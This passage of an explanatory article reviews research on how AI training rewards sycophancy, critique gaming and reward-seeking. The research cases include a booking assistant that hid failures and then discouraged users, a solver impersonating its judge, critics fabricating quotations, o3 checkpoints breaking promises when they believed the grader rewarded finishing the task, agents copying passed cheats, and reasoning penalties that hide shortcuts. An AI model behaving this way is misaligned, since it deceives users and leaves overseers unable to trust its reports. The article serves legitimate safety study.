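They also used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. Filtering helped in several settings, but none of the four versions they tried was consistently best. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the trained model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the trained model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded. The model instead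 learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The filter's input included the failed booking, and its instructions described hiding an error from the user as deceptive, but it still let the discouragement through. A filter of this kind is a second evaluator with its own false positives. If the ratings stay the same, training shifts towards behaviour that the user likes and the filter misses.

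Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable alternative. When a trained model could reason privately before replying, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. It often showed some willingness to manipulate them, supposedly for their benefit, but rarely stated an openly harmful motive.

### How far the simulation carries

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some users reward harmful replies, so their experiment shows how such feedback affects training, but not how many people give it. They also made the booking tool fail every time, and in the advice conversations a harmful choice always led to a good experience. A copy of the starting policy played the user in three of the four settings, so the policy may have learned to please a model that shares its quirks.

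Feedback was also much more frequent than in a real product. One conversation in eight became a training example, whereas Meta's users gave a heart to one message in a thousand. If 2% of those users were gameable and reacted as often as everyone else, they would give two hearts per 100,000 messages. A chatbot that sends a billion messages would still receive 20,000 hearts from them, which might be enough to learn from.

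OpenAI's training also had other rewards to counteract the thumbs signal, so the GPT-4o update is better evidence that user ratings can matter in a realistic mix of rewards. Approval was the only reward in the simulation, which makes it better evidence of what ratings do without other rewards to counteract them. Williams and colleagues respond to the objection about realism by saying that their argument needs only a small minority of users to give such feedback. They add that a trial with real people would be expensive and could raise ethical problems.

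### When training increases agreement

Ordinary ratings may favour agreement much less strongly than these simulated users did. Shapira and colleagues, whose analysis connects raters' preferences to the learned reward, also worked out how far training then raises agreement with a user's false belief. For the ideal policy under the KL penalty, the change in the share of agreeing responses is

p × (1 − p) × (A − C) / M.

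Here p is the share of agreeing responses before training. A is the average of exp(reward / β) over the agreeing responses, C is the same average over the correcting ones, and M is the average over all of them. Agreement therefore rises exactly when A is greater than C.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, each agreeing response scores 0.6, each correcting response scores 0.4, and β is 0.4. Then A is about 4.48, C is 2.72 and M is 3.07. The formula gives an increase of 9 percentage points, to 29%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same rewards would have raised the figure to 1.6%, because training would have had few agreeing responses to reinforce.

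When optimisation is weak, comparing average rewards is enough, as Luo and colleagues did to predict which drawer a robot would open. Under stronger optimisation, rare high scores can reverse the result. Suppose all agreeing responses score 1, while correcting responses score 0 in 95% of cases and 3 in the other 5%. The agreeing responses have a much higher average, and with β at 1 agreement rises. With β at 0.5, where optimisation is stronger, agreement falls because training concentrates on the few excellent corrections. Rare but very persuasive flattery could instead increase agreement, and a developer who compared only averages would miss it.

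Shapira and colleagues also found that a model gave in to users more often after RLHF than before. They acknowledge that their reward scores may reflect the encouraging style of the agreeing responses as well as the agreement itself, because they told a model to support the user when generating those responses and to put accuracy first when generating the correcting ones. The three reward models were also small, with at most seven billion parameters, so the finding that agreement scored higher on 30–40% of prompts may not hold for commercial systems.

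### A penalty for agreement

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief:

penalty = β × ln(A / C), or zero if C is at least as large as A.

In the first example this comes to 0.2, which cancels the advantage of the agreeing responses and leaves their share at 20%. Shapira and colleagues proved that, of all the policies that don't increase agreement, the resulting policy is the closest to what RLHF would produce without the adjustment. The adjustment changes the balance between agreeing and correcting but not the ranking within either group, so a clear correction still scores higher than a confusing one.

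The penalty keeps sycophancy at its starting level but does not reduce it. The training program must also identify when a user's belief is false and detect when a response endorses it. A response can endorse a belief through selective emphasis without stating agreement, and a policy trained with the penalty may learn to do that, much as the booking assistant got past its filter. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy.

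They also suggest that people who rate answers to their own questions may share the false belief in the question, and may favour an answer simply because it matches what they think. An independent rater is less likely to share the mistake. If this conjecture is right, thumbs data should encourage sycophancy more than paid evaluators' judgments do.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less so, in three public collections of human preferences. In the first, Chatbot Arena, users vote on answers to their own prompts. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if the requests were their own. Community Alignment gathered judgments from people in five countries to study differences in values.

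| Preference for the more agreeable response | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 points | +10.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 points | +14.5 points | +4.1 points |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 points | +3.4 points | −2.3 points |

The last row fits the conjecture, because the users who voted on their own conversations were the most favourable to unjustified agreement. The first row doesn't, because the overall preference for agreement was slightly stronger among the crowdworkers. The collections also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so comparing them doesn't settle who should rate. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, which led Bhattacharjee and colleagues to doubt that people generally teach models to flatter. A reward model could still learn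 from the justified cases that agreement earns approval, and then apply this to the unjustified ones.

### Sycophancy in late 2026

Language models remained sycophantic after the GPT-4o rollback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did drop answers. When the user named an alternative, most of the versions with further training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

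*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured the default behaviour of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from OpenAI. On one benchmark, the model agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers to factual questions, it answered correctly 59.6% of the time by default and 81.9% of the time when instructed to put accuracy before agreement. Much of the fault therefore lay in the model's default behaviour, since it could resist the pressure when told to.

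An AI judge could also reward this behaviour, so a developer would not necessarily avoid it by replacing every human rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an AI judge, and varied whether the judge's instructions emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points compared with suppressing them. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. When they chose values at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it.

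Personalisation had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven points, with no further training. This is consistent with OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

Some developers now train directly against sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, cites a document that covers the GPT-4o rollback and describes a reward signal meant to reduce sycophancy. Developers seldom disclose how much weight they give each signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much thumbs data still contributes.

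### Approval now and benefit later

One could object that pleasing users is a large part of an assistant's job. Users are often the best judges of whether an answer addressed their question, suited their level of knowledge or sounded condescending. Han and colleagues argue that paid raters follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share ordinary users' priorities. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. An assistant that ignored approval could also become needlessly contrary, and a penalty on all agreement would punish it for confirming true statements.

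Naveed and Fain's experiments with people give this objection some support. They had 200 people discuss public policy with one of four versions of the model, and another 198 use its feedback to improve their own emails. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. There was no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the finished emails, so the accuracy-first version had no measurable benefit on these tasks to offset its lower ratings. However, with about 50 people per version, the studies may have been too small to detect modest effects, and neither tested whether people left with a false belief.

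Other experiments have found a downside to sycophancy. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean-language article on sycophancy, summarises a study of 2,405 people by Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford, published in *Science* in March 2026. After a single conversation with a sycophantic model about a personal conflict, participants were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make peace. They also trusted that model more and were more inclined to use it again. In one exploratory measure, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% without the sycophancy.

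A second article, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), reports a similar split in a study by Braden Hall and William Hart. They had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or an ordinary one. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and explained their thinking at greater length. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one.

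A developer might instead reward a slower signal than a click, such as whether people come back. Meta chose hearts partly because they were associated with people returning. For each additional ten percentage points of a new user's first-day feedback that were hearts, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher. But Cheng's participants wanted to return to the assistant that had made them less willing to apologise. People who return to a product value something about it, but that may be the validation itself.

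Asking users for the rating later would penalise failures they discover only afterwards, such as an invented hotel booking. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 2025, found that some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, but soon came back to say they regretted it and that the words were not their own. A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would have recorded only their first reaction.

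The same analysis found signs in about one conversation in 2,000 that a user had adopted a distorted view of reality, such as an elaborate conspiracy theory, and in many cases had acted on it. Among conversations with the potential for such distortion, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation of what the user already believed. Most of the affected users kept their beliefs and expressed no regret. They might have rated the assistant just as highly if asked a month later, so a developer would have to check whether the claims were true to find the harm.

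## Written critiques as a source of reward

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but not why. Written feedback can give the reason, and developers use it in training in two ways. In the first, an evaluator reads a critique of the work, often written by another AI model, before scoring the work. In the second, the reward model writes its own critique and gets more reward in training when that critique resembles a person's critique of the same work.

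A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, however much the rater noticed. Suppose a rater prefers an answer about the French Revolution that is more accurate, more detailed and more polite than the alternative. Any of the three could be the reason, so a reward model has to infer it from other comparisons. If detailed answers usually win, the model may reward detail even when the detail is wrong. A written critique such as "the other answer gets the main cause wrong" removes most of this uncertainty.

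A written critique is also harder to match by luck than a choice between two responses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studied generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses and then name the better one. Developers usually reward these models only for the right choice, which a guess achieves half the time. A model that understands 60 of 100 comparisons and guesses the other 40 will get about 80 right, a quarter of them by luck. The paper found that flawed critiques accompanied a similar or larger share of right choices: 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller specialised model. It counted a critique as flawed if it was too unlike a human one, so these figures may include some valid criticisms that the person didn't make.

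### Critics that help people find faults

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained a language model on human critiques of summaries, then asked people to find as many faults as they could in new summaries. People who saw eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more faults than people without help.

To check whether people given help were simply accepting false criticisms, the researchers also used summaries in which the writer had deliberately planted a flaw. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the criticisms made with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those made without it, so the extra criticisms were about as reliable as the others. However, the models were better at recognising that a summary was flawed than at explaining the flaw, and this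 gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. A model may therefore fail to mention a flaw that it has in some sense detected.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that criticises computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each one, so raters knew which fault to look for in the critiques. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

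CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. The more claims a critique makes, the likelier it is to include both the real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable by generating 28 partial and complete critiques and choosing the one with the highest total of

reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised.

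Raising k favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also invent more. The researchers didn't know which value of k would produce the best training data. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer.

The critic also found faults in ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and a persuasive critique could itself lower a rating. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether ratings made with the critic's help produce a better policy. They warn that a critic could remove some human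 biases but introduce consistent new ones.

### Rewarding resemblance to a human critique

Wang and colleagues used the second method. Their human critiques came from HelpSteer3, a collection of preferences with written explanations. For each pair of responses, the reward model writes a critique and names a winner. GPT-5 mini then picks out the key arguments in this critique and in the person's, and counts the matches. A match must make the same point about the same response. The reward in training is

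- −1 if the output has the wrong format;
- 0 if the model names the wrong winner;
- 1 + λ × R if it names the right one.

The process reward R is 1 when the similarity exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets its weight. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, similarity to the human critique's key arguments gave the right verdict 86% of the time, compared with 49% for asking GPT-5 mini directly whether each critique was correct.

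Similarity can mean several things. Recall is the share of the person's points that the generated critique covers. Precision is the share of the generated points that match one of the person's. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a person gave two reasons for a preference.

| Generated critique | Points counted | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
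| One matching point | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Every criticism the model can think of | 12 | 2 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| One matching point and three others | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| The same four, with the matching point written six times and every copy counted | 9 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The long list gets full marks on recall because its ten irrelevant criticisms do not lower the score. When Wang and colleagues rewarded recall, the model learned to write too many criticisms, and its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. F1 removes this incentive by penalising unmatched criticisms.

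Longer training under F1 and a learned substitute for it produced another failure. The model repeated identical criticisms, and its outputs became extremely long. The process reward rose while the outcome reward, for naming the right winner, fell. The paper doesn't explain how the copies earned credit, but counting each one as a match towards precision would be enough. In the last row of the table, the copies outweigh the three unmatched points and lift F1 above the 0.5 threshold, although they add nothing new. If the scorer also counted the copies towards recall, it would treat both human reasons as covered, and F1 would reach 0.8.

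Training can favour such a model even though it picks the right winner less often. With λ at 1, a model that picks the right winner 80% of the time and earns the process reward in half of those cases averages a reward of 1.2. A model that is right only 70% of the time but always earns the process reward when it is right averages 1.4.

To fix this, the researchers told GPT-5 mini to check for repetition first and give a score of zero if it found any. They also told it to match each generated argument only once. Paraphrased repetition would presumably be harder to catch. Giving no process reward for a wrong choice also helped. Without this rule, critique similarity stagnated or declined late in training.

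Human critiques were available for only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs. For the rest, a second model, MetaRM, learned to predict the reward from the text of the generated critique. The researchers kept updating it during training because a frozen version became less accurate as the critiques changed. Using the process reward only where human critiques existed worked worse than not using it at all, which Wang and colleagues attribute to conflicting rewards.

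The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for versions of a seven-billion-parameter model.

| Reward in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right choice only | 61.6% |
| Right choice and critique, with critique credit even for wrong choices | 62.8% |
| Full method | 63.4% |

The paper reports 64.8% for the full method, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%, so critiques added about two points. The paper emphasises a larger lead over two existing reward models built on the same base model, which averaged 57.6% and 59.0%. However, the version rewarded only for right choices is a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same data as the full method.

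The benefit was larger when the reward model was put to use. When it picked the best of eight programs in a coding benchmark, 86.0% of its picks passed the tests, compared with 75.0% for the version rewarded only for correct choices and 77.1% with no selection. Wang and colleagues also trained a policy on each reward model. Four AI judges preferred the responses of the policy trained on the full method's reward model 52% of the time and those of the other policy 39% of the time, though AI judges may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward model.

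The reward model is still scored against a person's opinion. If the person missed a serious fault, a model that reports the fault loses precision, while one that repeats the person's mistake is counted as matching.

### Whether critics make evaluators more accurate

An evaluator with a critic can still be wrong, either by ignoring a good critique or by believing a bad one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming problems or visual puzzles, a second copy of that model criticise the solution, and a weaker model judge it. They compared this judge with one that was given only the solver's defence. In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's classification score by 7 to 16 points, mostly by reducing false positives. In the other two, it made no difference.

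The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its claims. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

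The same conditions help explain two studies with people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) had paid raters check facts in an AI's responses, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right about 60% of the time, while unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Showing raters only its search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy to 73.3%. Adding its reasoning and verdict helped when the verdict was right but hurt when it was wrong, so there was no significant overall gain. Opposing arguments from the same fact-checker didn't help either. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, evidence alone no longer made a difference, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

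Debate worked better in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), where 507 participants judged claims about unfamiliar technologies. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser arguing for one answer left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, but it also finished higher. These debaters probably knew much more about the subject than the participants did, whereas Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was less accurate than the people it was helping. When weaker AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which was not a statistically significant change.

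### Training the critic and the policy together

These studies kept the critic fixed, but a critic trained to win the judge's approval can learn to exploit the judge too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. The solver's reward r was the share of eight judge votes in its favour, and the critic received 1 − r.

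Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or another participant, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak. Training on the ground-truth reward reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

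This worked only after the researchers limited critiques to 150 words or fewer. In early experiments without a limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and shortening its responses, the critic routinely made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions did not stop it from attacking them, since only attacks could earn reward. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

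### When a critique is easier to check than the work

Saunders and colleagues justified using critics by noting that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. This is true when the critique identifies something specific that the evaluator can inspect separately. If a logic puzzle has a hundred conditions, an evaluator must check all of them to accept a solution, but only condition 37 to confirm that the solution breaks it. Similarly, a critic can name an input on which a program fails, and the evaluator can run the program on that input.

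In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the faults in a mathematical proof and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. When the reward depended only on closeness to an expert's score, the verifier could earn full reward by scoring a bad proof correctly while inventing its faults. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Adding its assessment to the reward raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so the figure may be too favourable. Shao and colleagues found that checking reported faults is easier for models to learn than finding them. In the last two rounds of training, automatic checking replaced human labelling, and the resulting labels agreed well with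 experts' judgments.

The advantage applies mainly to showing that work is wrong. One confirmed fatal error is enough to reject a proof, but accepting it depends on the critic's ability to find errors. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of catching an error, ten attempts will all miss it about 11% of the time. If the critic cannot recognise that kind of error at all, more attempts won't help.

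Some critiques are no easier to check than the work they criticize. An evaluator may have to read a whole text to confirm that its summary leaves out an important theme. If a critic had correctly said that the simulated hand of 2017 was not touching the ball, a rater could not have confirmed it from the original camera view. A valid criticism may also not settle what the evaluator has to decide. Kenton and colleagues' judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. The judge might therefore have to solve the problem itself.

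## Whether trained models come to aim at the grader's approval

Training selects behaviour that scores well, and this alone could explain nearly every failure described so far. The simulated hand of 2017, for example, could have learned to hover in front of the ball without representing the rater. A stronger claim is that some trained models do represent the grader and choose their behaviour based on what they believe it rewards. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

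As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, compare this to a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so the agent's score could not show that it had learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

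If selection alone explains a bad habit, developers can fix it by no longer rewarding it. But a reward-seeking model might respond to a corrected grader by looking for another weakness in it, and might behave well only when it expects someone to grade the result.

### Cotra's argument

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the case for the stronger claim in July 2022, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagined a company that trains one large model to do almost any job a person can do remotely at a computer. People judge the results, and reinforcement learning raises the scores. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

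1. Training on such varied work gives the model a good understanding of the world, including its own training and the people who score it.
2. The scores are sometimes wrong, because people have blind spots and biases. On some tasks, a misleading answer scores higher than an honest one.
3. A model that works out what will score well, and does that, therefore earns more on average than a model that is always honest. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".
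4. Training strengthens whatever earns more. Penalties for deception apply only to the deception that people catch, so they may teach the model to deceive more carefully.
5. Good behaviour in training is then weak evidence of good behaviour later, when the model has enough power that people can no longer correct it.

Cotra argued that a model might play the training game even if it did not value reward for its own sake. A model with some other goal might do so because a low score would lead its developers to change it.

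Cotra's argument depends on the assumptions that the company takes only basic precautions and that this kind of training is enough to produce very powerful systems. Step 3 also holds only if errors in the scores are common and predictable enough to make modelling the grader worthwhile.

### Turner's objection and the replies

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputed a common assumption behind such arguments, that very capable systems will become reward optimizers. Turner argued that nothing about the training method makes this likely. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward than the pizza.

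The essay covers policy-gradient methods that do not plan ahead, a group that includes some of the most common ways of training language models. After each attempt, the training program adjusts the policy roughly like this:

adjustment ∝ A × ∇ log π(action | situation).

Here π is the probability that the policy gave to the action, and ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes the action more probable. A measures how far the reward exceeded what was expected. The reward only sets the size and sign of the adjustment, and the policy never has to observe it. Training strengthens whatever computation led to the action, which might amount to "tidy the room", "run right" or "please the grader". A robot that learned early on to tidy rooms may keep aiming at that, and training won't reinforce tampering with the reward unless the robot tries it.

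One reply is that the essay covers too few methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern considered reward the target of a broad range of algorithms. Some algorithms use a model of the world to search for actions with high predicted reward, as Ring and Orseau's idealized agent does. Even a method that doesn't plan can produce a network that plans for reward, if planning scored well across many training tasks.

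Language models also differ from the tidying robot in that they have read about tests, graders and reward before reinforcement learning begins. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts start by working out what the grader wants, and these average a reward of 0.95 while the others average 0.90. If those averages are treated as fixed scores, the share of such attempts rises from 1% to 60% under the earlier KL formula with β = 0.01. If no attempt started that way, the share would stay at zero, as Turner's argument implies. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the starting model already does and how much working out what the grader wants adds to its score.

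A habit of working out what the grader wants is different from valuing reward for its own sake. Turner has since pointed out that most reward hacking consists of unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers into a program. A model may do this because training taught it to make tests pass, even if it doesn't value the resulting reward.

"Reward" could also refer to several targets, and a model's behaviour would depend on which one it pursued. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a wider family of motives that training could favour. A classic reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current task, but a model might instead want training to reinforce each of its actions, or want its developers to deploy it. Redwood, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, considers these motives plausible because they are simple and consistent with good performance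 throughout training.

According to Redwood, an idealized reward-seeker would probably be noticeable at first. Developers could truthfully tell the model that some bad behaviour will earn reward and see whether it behaves that way. A model that aimed to be deployed might refuse, since the bad behaviour could prevent its deployment.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, tested the dispute experimentally. They define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader's preferences change. The definition covers models that value approval for its own sake and models that pursue it for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification.

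A model's written reasoning provides some evidence of whether it aims at the grader's approval. In one test, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. But a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, and its reasoning often doesn't match its final action. Stating a false grader preference in the prompt is also an unreliable test, because a capable model may suspect a trick.

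The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They generated articles, academic papers and textbook passages that treat an invented fact as true, and trained the model on them the same way models learn from ordinary text. For example, the documents might describe graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. A for-loop does the same job over several lines. The choice between them is purely stylistic, so the model has little reason of its own to prefer either.

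If the model then wrote more comprehensions, there would be at least three possible explanations. It might be aiming to satisfy the grader. It might have inferred that users like comprehensions too, and be trying to please them. Or exposure to so much text about comprehensions might have made it more likely to produce them.

To separate these, the researchers trained two copies on mirror-image documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards comprehensions and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers for-loops. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

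grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f).

The feature f is the use of comprehensions, and ¬f is the use of for-loops. G_f means the grader prefers f, D_¬f means the other authority prefers ¬f, and rate_f is how often the copy's programs show f relative to ¬f. A positive gap means the copy's behaviour follows the grader's preference more than the other authority's.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what the subtraction removes. Suppose a model uses comprehensions 50% of the time. Suppose also that the grader's preference moves this by 20 points in whichever direction the grader favours, the leadership's preference moves it by 5 points, and reading about comprehensions adds 10 points in both copies.

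| | Copy 1: grader prefers comprehensions | Copy 2: grader prefers for-loops |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 50 | 50 |
| Effect of the grader's preference | +20 | −20 |
| Effect of the leadership's preference | −5 | +5 |
| Effect of reading about comprehensions | +10 | +10 |
| Resulting rate | 75% | 45% |

The gap is 30 points, twice the difference between the grader's influence and the leadership's. The starting rate and the effect of extra reading cancel out. A researcher with only the first copy would see a rise of 25 points and could not tell how much of it was due to the grader.

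The opposing authority addresses the remaining explanation, that the model is trying to please someone other than the grader. A model that aims to please its developer has no reason to use the comprehensions the grader prefers if it believes the developer prefers for-loops. It might still assume that users share the grader's preference, so the researchers also ran versions in which the user was the opposing authority. In a third set, the opposing authority was a fictional EU regulation.

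They applied the method to several checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from an o3-family run that trained capabilities by reinforcement learning, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations and three choices of style, the checkpoints often sided with the grader over users or developers, and the gap tended to grow during training. When the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and the regulation against one another, the gaps stayed small and comparatively flat. Training had therefore not simply made the model more likely to obey any authority it read about.

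### Keeping a promise

Style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with honesty. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. In the test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to finish the task. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

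| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The third column shows why an ordinary honesty test could mislead a developer. If both checkpoints assumed that the test rewards honesty, the late one would break its promise in 9% of runs and the early one in 24%, so the developer would conclude that training had made the model more honest. But when the checkpoints believe the grader wants the task finished, the late one breaks its promise far more often than the early one. The late model's written reasoning often made the choice explicit. The pattern was the same in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

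These results weigh against a strong reading of Turner's essay, because a model trained by reinforcement learning alone came to put the grader's wishes above its developer's in some situations. They don't show that the model wanted reward for its own sake. The late checkpoint may have learned that a task consists of doing what the grader wants, much as a student may equate learning a subject with passing the exam.

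### Models with known aims

The researchers checked the method on models whose aims they knew, because nobody knows in advance what a real model aims at. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download: one to favour the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. In a test with short Python tasks, every version showed its largest gap in favour of the authority it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over the user by 81 points. The gaps for the user-pleasing version were smaller. The researchers attribute this to the version itself, since the original model already leaned towards the grader and the extra training had to overcome that.

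Two more models came from Redwood Research, which had trained them to reward-hack on coding tasks. The first, based on gpt-oss-120b, had an average gap of 86 points on list comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The second, based on Kimi K2.5, had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2 for its unmodified version. Redwood had separately judged that the first model absorbed the hacking more deeply. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest a general tendency to satisfy graders.

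As with planted secrets, an aim that researchers train into a model may be easier to detect than one that develops on its own. The gap also measures only the difference between two influences, so a model would score about zero whether it ignored both authorities or strongly respected both.

The main results come from intermediate checkpoints of one training run, so they show what capability training can produce, not how the released o3 behaves. Safety training might reduce the gap, or it might teach the model that graders reward honesty and leave the underlying sensitivity in place. The method also works only if the model treats the invented documents as true. One researcher expects this to become harder to achieve as models get better at detecting facts that conflict with their other knowledge.

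Another experiment suggests that models also cheat for reasons other than expecting the grader to approve. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated in 94% of cases after seeing a cheat that had passed. Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat marked "accepted", while a smaller majority copied one marked "rejected". Beliefs about the grader therefore mattered, but most agents cheated even when the label gave them a reason to expect failure. Imitation may explain much of the copying of rejected cheats, though some agents may have copied them on the chance that their own version would pass.

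### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers often read a model's reasoning to check whether it took shortcuts, so the reasoning can also be made to look good. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 40 of every 100 attempts and mentions them in its reasoning in 30 of those. If the developer penalises these mentions, the model might still take shortcuts in 40 attempts but mention them in only 10, which would raise the number of unmentioned shortcuts from 10 to 30.

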